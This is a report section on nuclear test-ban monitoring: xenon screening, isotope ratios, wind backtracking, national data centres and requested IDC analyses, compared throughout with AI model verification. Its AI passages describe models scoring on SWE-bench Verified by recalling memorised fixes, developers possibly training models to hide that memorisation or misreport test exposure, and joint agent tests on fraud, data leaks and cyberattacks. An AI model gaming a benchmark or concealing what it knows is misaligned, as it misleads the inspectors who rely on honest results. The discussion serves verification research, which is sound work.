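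The IDC handles these measurements much as it handles seismic ones. Each radionuclide emits gamma rays of known energies, so software can identify it from the peaks in a sample's spectrum. The results go into an Automatic Radionuclide Report, which analysts correct and issue as a Reviewed Radionuclide Report. The screening results then go into the Standard Screened Radionuclide Event Bulletin, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*.

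Particle samples receive one of five levels:

| Level | What the sample contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only natural radionuclides, in usual amounts |
| 2 | Only natural radionuclides, in unusual amounts |
| 3 | Artificial radionuclides that are typical of that station |
| 4 | A treaty-relevant radionuclide that is unusual there |
| 5 | Several treaty-relevant radionuclides at abnormal concentrations |

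Some European stations still record level 3 samples because of the 1986 Chornobyl accident. A level 5 sample goes automatically to two of the 16 laboratories, which can take seven days to analyse it.

Xenon samples have only three levels. Gheddou and Kalinowski, in *Trends in worldwide background of CTBT-relevant xenon isotopes based on IMS data*, counted more than 80,000 of them from 25 certified systems between September 2012 and August 2018:

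| Level | Rule | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| A | No xenon detected | 52% |
| B | Xenon detected, at a concentration normal for that station | 43% |
| C | Concentration above the station's threshold for abnormal readings | 4% |

The remaining 1% had no category. Level C therefore covered roughly 3,200 samples, but the CTBTO attributed xenon to only one nuclear test in that period. Level C, like "not screened out" in the seismic bulletin, can only mean that a sample deserves a closer look.

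The IDC calculates the threshold for level C from the station's own earlier samples, for example from the past 365 days. This keeps a station near an isotope plant from raising an alarm every week, but makes it less sensitive to a nuclear test. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air at a clean station and 2 at a station downwind of a plant. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) If a leak from a test added 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre at both stations, the clean station's sample would be level C. The other station's sample would be level B, because with 0.5 already in the air the total would be only 1.5.

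The threshold also adjusts slowly when background levels change. If a plant closes, its old emissions stay in the calculation for up to a year, and during that time the station's xenon threshold will be too high.

### Why isotope plants resemble explosions

Hospitals use technetium-99m as a tracer in medical imaging. It comes from molybdenum-99, which producers make by putting uranium targets in a reactor for about five to seven days and then dissolving them. This releases xenon with a mix of isotopes closer to an explosion's than the mix in power reactor fuel, which stays in the reactor for more than a year, long enough for the longer-lived isotopes to build up.

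The amounts can also be comparable. A one-kiloton explosion splits about 1.45 × 10²³ atoms, and about 6.7% of these fissions eventually produce an atom of xenon-133. The resulting activity is the number of atoms multiplied by the decay rate:

9.7 × 10²¹ atoms × 1.53 × 10⁻⁶ per second ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶ becquerels

This is an upper limit, since some xenon decays before the rest has formed. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes* estimates that a power reactor releases 10⁷ to 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-133 a day, but reports that isotope plants have sometimes released 10¹⁵ becquerels in a few hours. That is about 7% of the xenon-133 from a one-kiloton test. *STAX Project* (Auer, Hellman and Rizescu, 2021) estimates that the major isotope plants' combined emissions are about ten times those of all the world's power reactors.

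The highest readings occur downwind of individual plants. Gheddou and Kalinowski link detections at Charlottesville in Virginia and St. John's in Newfoundland to the plant at Chalk River in Canada. They link those in Stockholm and Freiburg to the Institute for Radioelements (IRE) at Fleurus in Belgium, and those at Darwin and in the Chatham Islands to a plant in Sydney. Stations in Cameroon, Tahiti and Panama have a clean background.

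Chalk River stopped making medical isotopes at the end of October 2016, and xenon levels at Charlottesville and St. John's fell. Hoffman and Berg found little change in the median concentration across all the stations they studied, partly because other producers had increased their output. In two months of data from the chimney at Fleurus, total emissions were about 10% higher in the month when Chalk River was not producing.

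Chalk River's reactor, which kept operating for research, had accounted for only about 1 to 5% of the site's xenon emissions, but that still made it one of the world's larger sources. Many of its releases also had isotope ratios in the range expected from a nuclear explosion, and Hoffman and Berg conclude that screening by ratios alone would produce many false positives near high-flux reactors like this one. They count 124 such reactors worldwide, either operating or temporarily shut down.

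### When isotope ratios work and when they fail

Wind dilutes all four isotopes equally, so their ratios don't depend on how far the gas has spread. If a plume contains 5.6 millibecquerels of xenon-133m and 0.1 of xenon-131m per cubic metre, the ratio is 56. If the gas is diluted tenfold, the concentrations fall to 0.56 and 0.01, but the ratio is still 56.

The ratios change with time because the isotopes decay at different rates. In *Statistical hypotheses and associated thresholds for CTBT-relevant nuclear event screening*, Liu, Kunkle and colleagues (2024) calculated the ratios for a uranium explosion and compared them with the flags in the IDC's reports. A flag appears when a ratio is above the threshold.

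| Days after the explosion | 133m / 131m | 133 / 131m | 133m / 133 | 135 / 133 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 2,410 | 0.065 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 118 | 2,250 | 0.053 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 1,840 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 1,240 | 0.011 | Almost 0 |
| 20 | 1.26 | 634 | 0.002 | Almost 0 |
| *Current threshold* | 2 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 5 |
| *Proposed threshold* | 10 | 500 | 0.01 | 1 |

Two of the current flags are practically useless because a plume may take one to several days to reach a station. The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 is below its threshold after one day, and the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 drops below its threshold during the second day.

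The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m takes longer to fall below its threshold. If the plume in the example arrives after five days, its ratio of 56 is far above the threshold of 2 and is good evidence of an explosion. Interpolation between the last two dates gives a ratio of 3 after about 16 days. That would still trigger the flag, but it would no longer be good evidence, because outliers among isotope plants' releases also exceed 2, as Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues reported in September 2025 in *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges*. After about 18 days the explosion's ratio would drop below 2 and the flag would disappear.

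Raising the threshold to 10 would remove many false flags. At Charlottesville, more than 5% of the ratios measured from 2014 to 2023 were above 2, but fewer than 5% were above 10. But the higher threshold would shorten the time after an explosion when the ratio could still flag it, from about 18 days to 11. For gas that seeps out slowly, that loss would outweigh the benefit, so the IDC might do better to report the ratio with its uncertainty and let states see how close it is to each threshold.

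A sample can also contain an unusual amount of xenon but have a normal isotope ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the Takasaki samples linked to North Korea's 2013 test had a ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m between 0.1 and 1, which is normal for that station. The samples stood out only when the researchers plotted the concentrations of the two isotopes against each other.

Newer measurements suggest that isotope plants and explosions may be easier to tell apart than simulations had implied. Kalinowski (2025) reports in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities* that the isotopic ratios in the plants' releases differ from those typical of an explosion whenever xenon-131m is present. However, a faint plume may contain too little xenon-131m to measure.

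Kalinowski and colleagues also found that the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 from isotope plants and power reactors never exceeded the threshold of 5, but more than 5% of the ratios measured at Charlottesville did. Research reactors or measurement errors at very low concentrations could explain the difference. Stack data from a few plants probably don't represent everything that reaches a station.

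### Tracing the air backwards

To find where a sample's xenon could have come from, the IDC uses FLEXPART, a program that follows large numbers of imaginary particles through recorded winds. In backward mode, the particles start at the station during the hours when it collected the sample, and the program traces them back to earlier places and times. For each square on the map and each time interval, it calculates a dilution factor M, which gives the concentration at the station per becquerel released there:

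concentration at the station = amount released × M

Suppose the station measured 0.001 becquerels per cubic metre. If M is 10⁻¹⁶ for a square containing an isotope plant, the plant would have needed to release 10¹³ becquerels. If M is 10⁻¹⁹ for a remote mountain range, a release there would have needed to be 10¹⁶ becquerels, about two thirds of all the xenon-133 a one-kiloton test could produce. The plant is a much more plausible source. These figures leave out radioactive decay, which the IDC corrects for afterwards.

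One sample usually leaves a very large area where the source could be, and Tchekounang Njila and Ekimov point out that radionuclide data can never locate a source as precisely as seismic waves. Further samples, including those without xenon, narrow the area. A suspected site becomes less likely if its gas should have reached a second station but that station detected nothing. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* combined 57 detections and non-detections from four stations in this way. Xenon from civilian plants complicates the calculation because researchers rarely know how much of it each sample contains.

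The same method can show which samples belong together. A conference abstract, *how SRS Fields can be used for Identifying Samples* (2023), proposes using it to find weaker samples that may come from the same release as a level 5 sample. Notes for a technical meeting by the CTBTO (2022) suggest that the screened bulletin could eventually combine all the samples that share a possible source region with a single event. Samples together with a seismic event in that region at the right time would be much stronger evidence than either detection alone.

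### Cutting emissions and sharing release data

The CTBTO cannot order a plant to emit less, so it has worked with producers on a voluntary basis. *Medical isotope producers and the CTBTO join forces to reduce radioxenon emissions* (2013) reports that a Belgian producer agreed in 2013 to work with the CTBTO on cutting its releases. The CTBTO's *Mitigating Effects of Xenon Emissions* describes a series of workshops to find solutions that don't disrupt the supply of medical isotopes. The fifth, held in Brussels in May 2015, covered production processes, monitoring technology and ways to reduce the effect of emissions, according to the CTBTO's *WOSMIP V* (2015).

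Researchers have proposed a voluntary limit of 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day for each plant, a level they considered both harmless to the network and achievable. A release of 10¹⁵ becquerels is 200,000 times that. A plant that holds xenon-133 for 60 days before venting it releases only about 1/2,800 of the original activity. But the equipment costs money and mainly benefits the monitoring network, so producers have only a weak incentive to meet a voluntary limit.

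The alternative is to measure what the plants release and allow for it. The Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX) project puts radiation detectors in the chimneys of isotope plants and reactors. Friese, Burnett and colleagues describe the first two experimental detectors, at Fleurus and at Australia's nuclear research organisation. By 2023 STAX had a year and a half of data from one isotope plant, over two years from two boiling-water reactors and one year from two gas-cooled reactors, according to Friese, Petts and colleagues in *Radioxenon emissions from nuclear power plants and medical isotope production facilities*.

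If a plant's detector shows a release of 8 × 10¹² becquerels and M is 10⁻¹⁶, the plant's expected contribution at the station is 0.0008 becquerels per cubic metre. If the station measures 0.001, only 0.0002 remains unexplained, which may be within the error of the wind model. In *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)*, Metz, Bowyer and colleagues (2022) used the data to predict concentrations at the two monitoring stations closest to Fleurus and judged the initial results very valuable.

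In their September 2025 results, Kalinowski and colleagues use the chimney measurements to model each type of plant, including how its releases vary over a working day, and use the models to predict which isotopes a station could detect. Such models would be useful for plants without detectors, but they could not show whether a particular plant had an unusual release on a particular day, which an analyst with a level C sample needs to know.

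Better equipment at the monitoring stations also helps. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a potential for further enhancing IDC spectrum analysis methods*, describe three new xenon systems called SAUNA III, SPALAX NG and Xenon International. SPALAX NG completely separates the signals of xenon-131m and xenon-133m. Its detector also retains no gas from the previous sample. Older detectors do, and subtracting this leftover gas could produce false detections. The IDC detected xenon-131m and xenon-133m less often after it changed its calculations in 2018.

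More sensitive systems will probably also detect more civilian xenon, so the share of level A samples may fall. Their main benefit is measuring all four isotopes in more samples, since the isotope ratios are of little use without all four.

### When a high test score has an innocent cause

A high score on an AI test, like a high xenon reading, can have an innocent cause. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model has to write a fix for each bug, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The bugs and their original fixes are public, so a model may have seen both in training and could score well by recalling them.

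In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 rounds trying to extract memorised material about SWE-bench Verified tasks from three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so from a task's identification number alone.

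The audit doesn't show how much this raised scores. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, that would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, and memory may have helped on ordinary tasks too.

Other faults pushed scores down. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. For example, some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the correction, and others checked for features the task had never mentioned. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so further gains would have been weak evidence of real ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*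 also labels it "Flawed".

An inspecting body could distinguish memory from ability by comparing a model's results on public tasks and newly written ones. A model that solves 80% of the public tasks and 78% of the new ones probably has the ability, but one that drops to 50% on the new ones may have relied on memory, provided the two sets are equally difficult. The comparison becomes less useful over time, because new tasks can leak or enter the training data of later models.

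An isotope producer knows more than any inspector about its emissions, just as an AI developer knows more about the data its model was trained on. Both may have reasons to misreport. A producer that has accepted a limit on its releases would prefer to understate them, while a state planning a nuclear test might exaggerate a plant's releases to explain the xenon in advance. A developer advertising a model would play down the model's exposure to test tasks. If a treaty restricted very capable models, the developer might exaggerate that exposure so that inspectors would dismiss a high score.

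The nuclear system can detect some false emission data. If a plant reports too much or too little for months, the predicted concentrations at nearby stations will not match the measured ones. A false figure for a single day would be harder to detect, so a sealed detector that sends its readings directly to Vienna would be better than a number the producer enters.

OpenAI's method offers a similar check, because it worked on competitors' models without access to their training data. It can prove that a model has seen a task but not that it hasn't, since a developer could train the model not to recite what it remembers. Inspectors would learn more by searching the training data for the test tasks. Developers would want to keep that data confidential, so the search would have to run on their computers, where they might see the tasks. The body should therefore search only for tasks it is ready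 to retire.

If a developer claims that its model was trained on the tests, the body should treat the result as "insufficient data" and retest the model on new tasks, so that developers can't escape restrictions by deliberately training their models on the public tests.

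## Reanalysis of the same data by national data centres

A government that doubts the IDC's analysis of a xenon sample or a seismic event can have its own scientists examine the same measurements. Some national data centres do this routinely and have improved on the IDC's results, but many states cannot reanalyse the data themselves.

### The right to raw data

Paragraph 20 of the protocol, as the CTBTO prints it, gives every party access to all the network's data, "raw or processed", and to everything the IDC produces from them. A state can have data forwarded automatically, request particular recordings from the archive or search the IDC's database, all free of charge. It also has the right to obtain, through the IDC, recordings still held only at a station.

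Access to raw data matters most because it lets a state repeat every step of the IDC's analysis. With only the IDC's list of arrival times, a state could recalculate an event's location, but it couldn't tell whether the software had mistimed an arrival or missed a signal. The stations' digital signatures guard against tampering, even by the IDC. Because the IDC archives everything, scientists could go back to signals from June 2020 when governments later disagreed about them.

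However, a second analysis of the same recordings can't recover a signal that no station recorded. For that, a national centre needs additional stations.

### What national centres do with the data

The free "NDC in a box" software lets a national centre do much of the IDC's work on a smaller scale. It includes Geotool, for examining seismic recordings, and DTK-GPMCC, which looks for the same infrasound wave at several sensors and calculates its direction. A separate program, WebGrape, shows where the air in a radionuclide sample could have come from.

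Much of the routine work is checking what the IDC has flagged. In 2023 the Belgian centre reviewed 463 particle spectra, about nine a week, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*. It judged most of the flagged detections irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest.

Larger centres also develop their own methods. NORSAR, which runs Norway's centre, estimated the smallest event each station can detect in each part of the world. These estimates depend on the method used. In NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (2011), the threshold for one region of China was magnitude 3.69 when calculated only from events the ARCES array had detected, and 3.81 when events it had missed were included. The first figure was too low because an array detects very small events only when conditions are unusually good.

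NORSAR used such thresholds to reject the false SEL3 event in northwest Africa, but this corrected only the automatic list.

Germany provides a better example of a correction to a reviewed result. Koch, who worked at the Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources in Hannover, which runs the German centre, rechecked North Korea's 2009 test and exposed the weakness of the old screening rule. Selby, Marshall and Bowers, who worked at Blacknest, home of the British centre, made the scientific case for the newer rule. These national scientists helped to improve a rule that the IDC applies to every event, which is more valuable than correcting a single entry.

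### Mock violations

The German centre has organised regular exercises since 2007 in which national centres investigate a fictional treaty violation. The idea came from a 2006 workshop in Kyiv, according to *Scenario details of NPE 2012*, and the exercises are meant to test the IDC's products as well as the national centres' procedures. All national centres can take part. About 100 experts attended a 2014 workshop that focused on the previous year's exercise, according to the CTBTO's *National Data Centre experts share experiences and expertise*.

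The organisers usually start with a real event and add invented evidence. In the 2012 exercise, they secretly chose an event from the REB as the source of a fictional release of xenon and iodine, and added xenon from two ordinary sources. *The National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise NPE 2012* (Gestermann, Hartmann and colleagues, 2013) describes how participants traced the radioactivity back to a possible source region, listed the REB events there and used the isotope ratios to estimate when the release had happened. They then compared the remaining candidates with known mining blasts.

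Ross, Steinberg and colleagues, in *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*, describe two later exercises. In the 2019 scenario, the fictional state of Raetia had carried out a nuclear test. It deliberately released radioactive particles at a reactor site and reported an incident there to divert attention from the test's xenon. In the 2024 scenario there was no test, and a fictional state called Andlantis had manipulated data to accuse its neighbour, Bezores, of carrying one out.

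The 2024 evidence came in stages:

| Evidence from Andlantis | What it suggested | What it really was |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic data | An explosion in Bezores | Synthetic data based on a real earthquake near Terceira, in the Azores, with the time shifted by two hours |
| Infrasound from two mobile arrays | A blast | Invented signals, one of which resembled those from North Korea's 2013 test |
| A signal at a hydroacoustic station 5,500 km away | Confirmation of the event | A real signal from the earthquake |
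| Xenon at stations in Germany and Sweden | A leak from the test | Real samples, probably from civilian sources |
| Xenon from Andlantis's own measurements | A delayed leak | Invented concentrations |

The seismic data could easily have misled an analyst. When the organisers calculated the source from Andlantis's four stations, it appeared to push outwards equally in all directions, as an explosion does.

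Mitterbauer and Ulziisaikhan, in *Participation of the Austrian and the Mongolian NDCs*, explain how they recognised the data as fake. The fake recordings had only one sample every two seconds, so they couldn't show vibrations faster than one every four seconds. Their frequencies fitted neither an earthquake nor an explosion. They then looked at public recordings from stations 75 to 280 kilometres from the event, which had clear P and S waves, with frequencies up to 20 cycles per second, and faded over several minutes, as an ordinary earthquake's would.

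The xenon was harder to judge. WebGrape showed that the air sampled in Germany could have come from Bezores, but the display left out the isotope plant at Fleurus, which the organisers considered the more likely source. For the invented samples, the organisers chose 2.8 millibecquerels of xenon-133 and 0.63 of xenon-131m per cubic metre, a ratio of 4.4. They considered this ratio consistent with gas leaking out about seven weeks after an explosion. But Mitterbauer and Ulziisaikhan found that the figures fitted only if an analyst mistakenly compared fission yields (the number of atoms produced) with activities (the rate at which atoms decay).

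Analysts who agreed that this event was an earthquake therefore disagreed about whether the same two numbers were evidence of a nuclear test. The organisers do not appear to have published how many centres found the right solution, so the exercises are better evidence of the mistakes analysts can make than of how often they make them.

### How far xenon analyses differ

A separate exercise that began in December 2021 measured such differences more systematically. Ten organisations from Austria, Belgium, China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States analysed the same xenon data. The organisers had taken real measurements from 23 IMS stations in 2014 and added simulated xenon from 424 one-kiloton explosions, underground or underwater. Maurer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *1st Nuclear Explosion Signal Screening Open Inter-Comparison Exercise 2021*, scored the results with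 the Youden index:

J = share of explosion samples found − share of other samples wrongly flagged

A perfect analysis scores 1 and random guessing scores 0 on average. The median score for xenon-133 was 0.48 in the part of the exercise where participants predicted the civilian background. An analyst would get that score, for example, by finding 58% of the explosion samples and wrongly flagging 10% of the others.

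But the score depended heavily on how the organisers counted samples in which an explosion had added too little xenon to detect by itself. The median of 0.48 excludes these samples, and counting them as explosion samples reduced it to 0.13.

In another part, participants chose their own methods and had to identify suspicious samples. The organisers had included 103 scenarios with no explosion. Only one participant dismissed them, and that participant also dismissed many real explosions. False alarm rates were mostly below 5% per sample, but scenarios with many samples gave participants many chances to make a mistake. Participants with fewer false alarms also missed more of the explosion samples.

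The estimated source location depended strongly on which samples an analyst used. The likely source areas often extended for several hundred kilometres, and sometimes for about 2,500. Two states could therefore reach different conclusions without either making an obvious error. For xenon, access to the same data makes disagreements easier to investigate but does not necessarily resolve them.

### Equal access and unequal ability

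All seven countries in the xenon comparison already had specialists who could model how gas spreads through the atmosphere. Many states have far fewer staff. The 2024 mock violation was a training case for Ulziisaikhan, an early-career seismologist. Mitterbauer taught her by video for six months through a CTBTO mentoring programme. The two recommend, among other things, that future trainees already have an account for the CTBTO's secure website, so even logging in can be an obstacle.

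Small states can share the work. Belgium handles its seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic analysis together with the Netherlands and Luxembourg. This is cheaper than running three separate centres, but it gives the three governments one independent check instead of three.

Scientists and members of the public don't have the same right of access as states. The IDC sends its event lists to "authorized users designated by States Signatories" (Coyne, Kitov and colleagues, 2010, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) Monitoring*). Researchers outside this group need a separate arrangement, for example through the CTBTO's virtual Data Exploitation Centre. The treaty also requires states to protect information they receive in confidence.

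Public seismic networks partly make up for this, as the stations in the Azores did in the 2024 exercise. Outside scientists can often check an earthquake's location without IMS data. They have far fewer alternative sources of xenon data, so they depend more on what governments choose to publish.

### Joint tests of AI agents

Government AI institutes have begun to run tests together as the group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) still uses the network's earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The second joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

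The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. Participants came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe its two parts:

| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
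| Models tested | A (large, closed) and B (smaller, open) | E and F (both open) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 hacking puzzles, normally attempted ten times each |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | Australia, the EU and the UK |
| Who analysed the results | All participants, mostly in their own languages | The three testers, with Canada, Kenya and South Korea |

For the fraud and leak tasks, Singapore ran the agents and sent the results to the other institutes, whose staff read the transcripts and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Two other models, C and D, graded the same transcripts. Depending on the language, Model C's grades differed from the human readers' on 15 to 36% of tasks, and Model D's differed on 23 to 41%.

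People and the graders judged the same attempts, so differences in the agents' behaviour can't explain these disagreements. Some came from unclear rules. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, while some graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

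Even the published totals differ slightly. The Canadian analysis gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French one gives 60%, a difference of four or five tasks. Different rules for tasks that nobody could assess could explain this, but Model B's rate is the same in both analyses.

In the cyberattack tests, the institutes started from shared settings, and each then varied different ones: the randomness of the model's output (its "temperature"), the amount of text it could process, its instructions and its tools. The choice of puzzles had by far the largest effect. With one set of baseline settings, Model E solved about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one. The analysis mainly compares settings, so it is weak evidence of whether two institutes would get the same result from the same test.

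### What analysts could learn without new tests

Analysts answered some questions from stored transcripts, without new runs. To find out how a lower token limit would have affected the agents, they checked how many tokens (short pieces of text) each successful attempt had used. An attempt that succeeded after 800,000 tokens would pass with a limit of 1 million and fail with a limit of 500,000. Testing a higher limit required new runs, because the transcripts did not show what an agent would have done after reaching its limit. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference.

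The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the agents couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. The transcripts show that these failures were unfair, but finding out whether the agents would otherwise have succeeded would require repairing the tests and running them again.

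Access to the results would also help with reporting errors. Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis shows Model E getting worse at high temperatures while Model F barely changes, but their summary reverses the two. The detailed analysis is probably correct, because several of its calculations agree. Outsiders can't confirm this by repeating the tests, since the report identifies the models only by letters.

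Singapore and South Korea have also tested whether results depend on the software around the agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks that each country's institute ran in its own independently built test environment. Both used a model to play the human user, but in Korea's environment the agent had to decide when to consult the user, while in Singapore's the agent and user took turns. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Rereading a single set of transcripts can't establish whether a weakness is a quirk of one institute's software, but a weakness that appears in both environments is less likely to be one.

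An AI treaty would therefore need to give states access to complete transcripts, even though developers would probably object, and a way to have tests rerun on the same model. States with few resources would find it easier to reread transcripts than to rerun tests. Kenya contributed to the cyberattack analysis without running any of the tests, and states could similarly check a sample of an inspecting body's transcripts in their own languages. Rerunning tests takes computing power and engineers, so smaller states would probably need the inspecting body to do it for them.

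## What a state may ask the data centre to do

Many states lack the staff to reanalyse a suspicious event themselves, but the treaty lets them ask the IDC for extra work. The protocol, as the CTBTO publishes it, provides for four services besides the standard bulletins and access to data.

In a *special study* (paragraph 19), IDC experts re-examine the network's data to improve the standard values for an event, such as its location, depth or magnitude. In an *expert technical analysis* (paragraph 20(c)), they help a state work out what caused an event, and can also use data from the state's own sensors. In *national event screening* (paragraph 21), the IDC's computers regularly and automatically apply criteria written by a state to the standard bulletins. A state can also have the IDC install a program, supplied by the state, that calculates measurements not included in the IDC's operational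 manual (paragraph 22(b)).

The report names in the table come from the CTBTO's *Webinar for Expert Meetings on Special Studies (SPS) and Expert Technical Analysis*, and the rest from the protocol.

| Service | Who may ask | Cost to the state | What comes out | Whose product | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special study | A state or the organisation itself | None | Updated Event Bulletin or Updated Radionuclide Report | Probably the IDC's | All states |
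| Expert technical analysis | A state | None for "reasonable efforts" | State Requested Methods Report | The requesting state's | All states |
| National event screening | A state | None | Results of the state's own criteria | The requesting state's | The requesting state |
| State-supplied software | A state | None for "reasonable efforts" | New measurements of signals and events | The requesting state's | Not specified |

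Paragraph 19 doesn't specify who owns a special study. But it is under the heading for the IDC's standard products, so the study most likely belongs to the IDC, and every state has a right to see the IDC's products. The protocol doesn't define "reasonable efforts", so a state that wanted six months of expert work might have to pay for some of it. None of the four paragraphs sets a deadline.

National screening could fill gaps in the standard rules. For example, the IDC does not screen events with a body-wave magnitude (mb) below 3.5, but a state could ask for a daily list of every event above 3.0 within 300 kilometres of a former test site.

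A program that a state supplied under paragraph 22(b) would produce results that belong to that state. Separately, states give the IDC software to help it make its own products, such as Norway's threshold-monitoring display and the new American tool for analysts, which 25 national data centres had tried out by July 2025.

Other states would not have to agree on the method first, which could save a lot of time. The CTBTO reports that Working Group B has approved NET-VISA, in a version with long-term fixed values, as the starting point for the analysts' review, so it is due to replace GA. The approval came in 2025, 16 years after the workshop that led to the program.

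### Why the requesting state owns the answer

A state may ask the IDC what caused an explosion-like signal, and paragraph 20(c) makes the answer a product of that state. The IDC does the scientific work, while the state is responsible for the question, any data it added and how it uses the result. States make the final judgement on every event, and if the IDC answered in its own name, an international body would in effect be accusing or clearing a government. But if the IDC refused such requests, states with few specialists would have to rely on states with many.

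All parties can nevertheless see that result. The protocol gives no reasons for this, but the likely ones are good: a state can't quote only the parts that suit it, the suspected state's scientists can look for mistakes, and the IDC's experts don't work secretly for a rival of the governments that help pay for it.

The openness may also discourage requests. A government might not want to ask a question whose answer could publicly clear an adversary or reveal how much the government's own sensors can detect. The protocol opens the output to everyone but doesn't mention the data the state supplied. If the state kept that data secret, other governments would have little reason to believe a conclusion based on it.

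The ownership rule also doesn't completely keep the IDC from pronouncing on an event. Suppose an analyst fixed an event's depth at the surface, and a special study then finds a clear reflected wave that puts it at 38 ± 5 kilometres, far deeper than any borehole. Although the IDC has only improved a standard value, it has practically ruled out an explosion, and has done so in its own name. This seems acceptable because the calculation follows rules that apply to every event. An expert technical analysis involves more choices, so it makes sense for the state to own it.

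IDC staff make no such choices in national screening, which may explain why the results can stay private. A state can therefore have the IDC watch a neighbour's test site without announcing its suspicions.

### One request from trigger to report

In a hypothetical case, the REB lists an event with an mb of 3.9 in a mining region of state B. Nobody could measure its surface waves, and its depth is fixed at the surface, so screening classes it as "insufficient data". Nine days later, a station downwind reports an abnormal amount of xenon. State A, which borders the region, suspects a small nuclear test. *Technical Analysis (ETA) and Special Studies* (Tipka and Prior, 2025) gives the same kinds of trigger: raised radionuclide levels or seismic activity that suggests a test.

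State A first requests a special study to improve the location. IDC staff find an earlier collapse in the same region, whose position is known from satellite images, and compare the recordings of the two events. Waves from the new event reach a station to the west 1 second earlier, relative to a station to the east, than waves from the old one did. If the waves travel at 8 kilometres per second, the distance between the events is:

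8 × 1 / 2 = 4 kilometres

Dividing by two is necessary because moving the source 4 kilometres west shortens one path by 4 kilometres and lengthens the other by the same amount. Errors in the travel-time tables mostly cancel because the waves from both events cross nearly the same rock. The new event was therefore 4 kilometres west of the old one, under a working mine. The IDC issues this location in an Updated Event Bulletin.

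A mine could still hide a test, so state A asks for an expert technical analysis and supplies recordings from two of its own stations. The staff use them to estimate the event's *moment tensor*, a set of numbers that describes how the source pushed and pulled the surrounding rock in each direction. The average of three of these numbers shows whether the source expanded or shrank:

M(average) = (M(east) + M(north) + M(vertical)) / 3

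The average of the three values is clearly positive for an explosion and close to zero for an ordinary earthquake. Here the values are −1, −1 and −3 in relative units, which average about −1.7. The negative average means that the rock moved inwards, as it does when a mine collapses.

The cavity left by a nuclear explosion can collapse too, so the staff search the archive for an earlier explosion at the mine. They find none, then use wind records to trace the xenon backwards. The air had passed over both the mine and a medical isotope plant whose normal daily release could have produced the measured concentration.

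The State Requested Methods Report sets out these results and the methods used to obtain them. It can state that the measurements fit a collapse and that the xenon has a plausible civilian source, but state A must decide whether that evidence is enough. State B can read the same report.

The data from state A's own stations is the weakest part of this evidence. The network's stations sign their recordings, but state A's may not. In the 2024 exercise for national data centres, a fictional state invented recordings that looked like an explosion. The IDC should therefore repeat the calculation without state A's data and report both results. If the average changed from −1.7 to roughly zero, readers would know how much the conclusion depended on state A's honesty.

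### What exists today

The IDC can already do much of this work, but the formal procedures for requesting it are still drafts. In *Expert Technical Analysis procedures at the International Data Center, CTBTO* (2015), Rozhkov called the subject "complex and not well defined" and hoped to have a tested service ready before the treaty enters into force. Ten years later, Tipka and Prior reported that the CTBTO had spent several years preparing procedures and use cases.

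The CTBTO's *Expert Meetings on Special Studies (SPS) and Expert Technical Analysis (ETA)* describes a plan to present a "minimum viable concept" at a meeting in Vienna on 20–24 October 2025. This means the simplest version of the two services that states could use. The draft covers how a state makes a request, how the IDC decides which requests come first, how experts agree on a list of methods and add to it, and what the reports might contain. It also defines the difference between a special study and an expert technical analysis, so even that distinction was still open to comment.

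The CTBTO has scheduled a webinar on the latest drafts for 20 October 2026 and the next in-person meeting for October 2027. The procedures seem unlikely to be final before that meeting.

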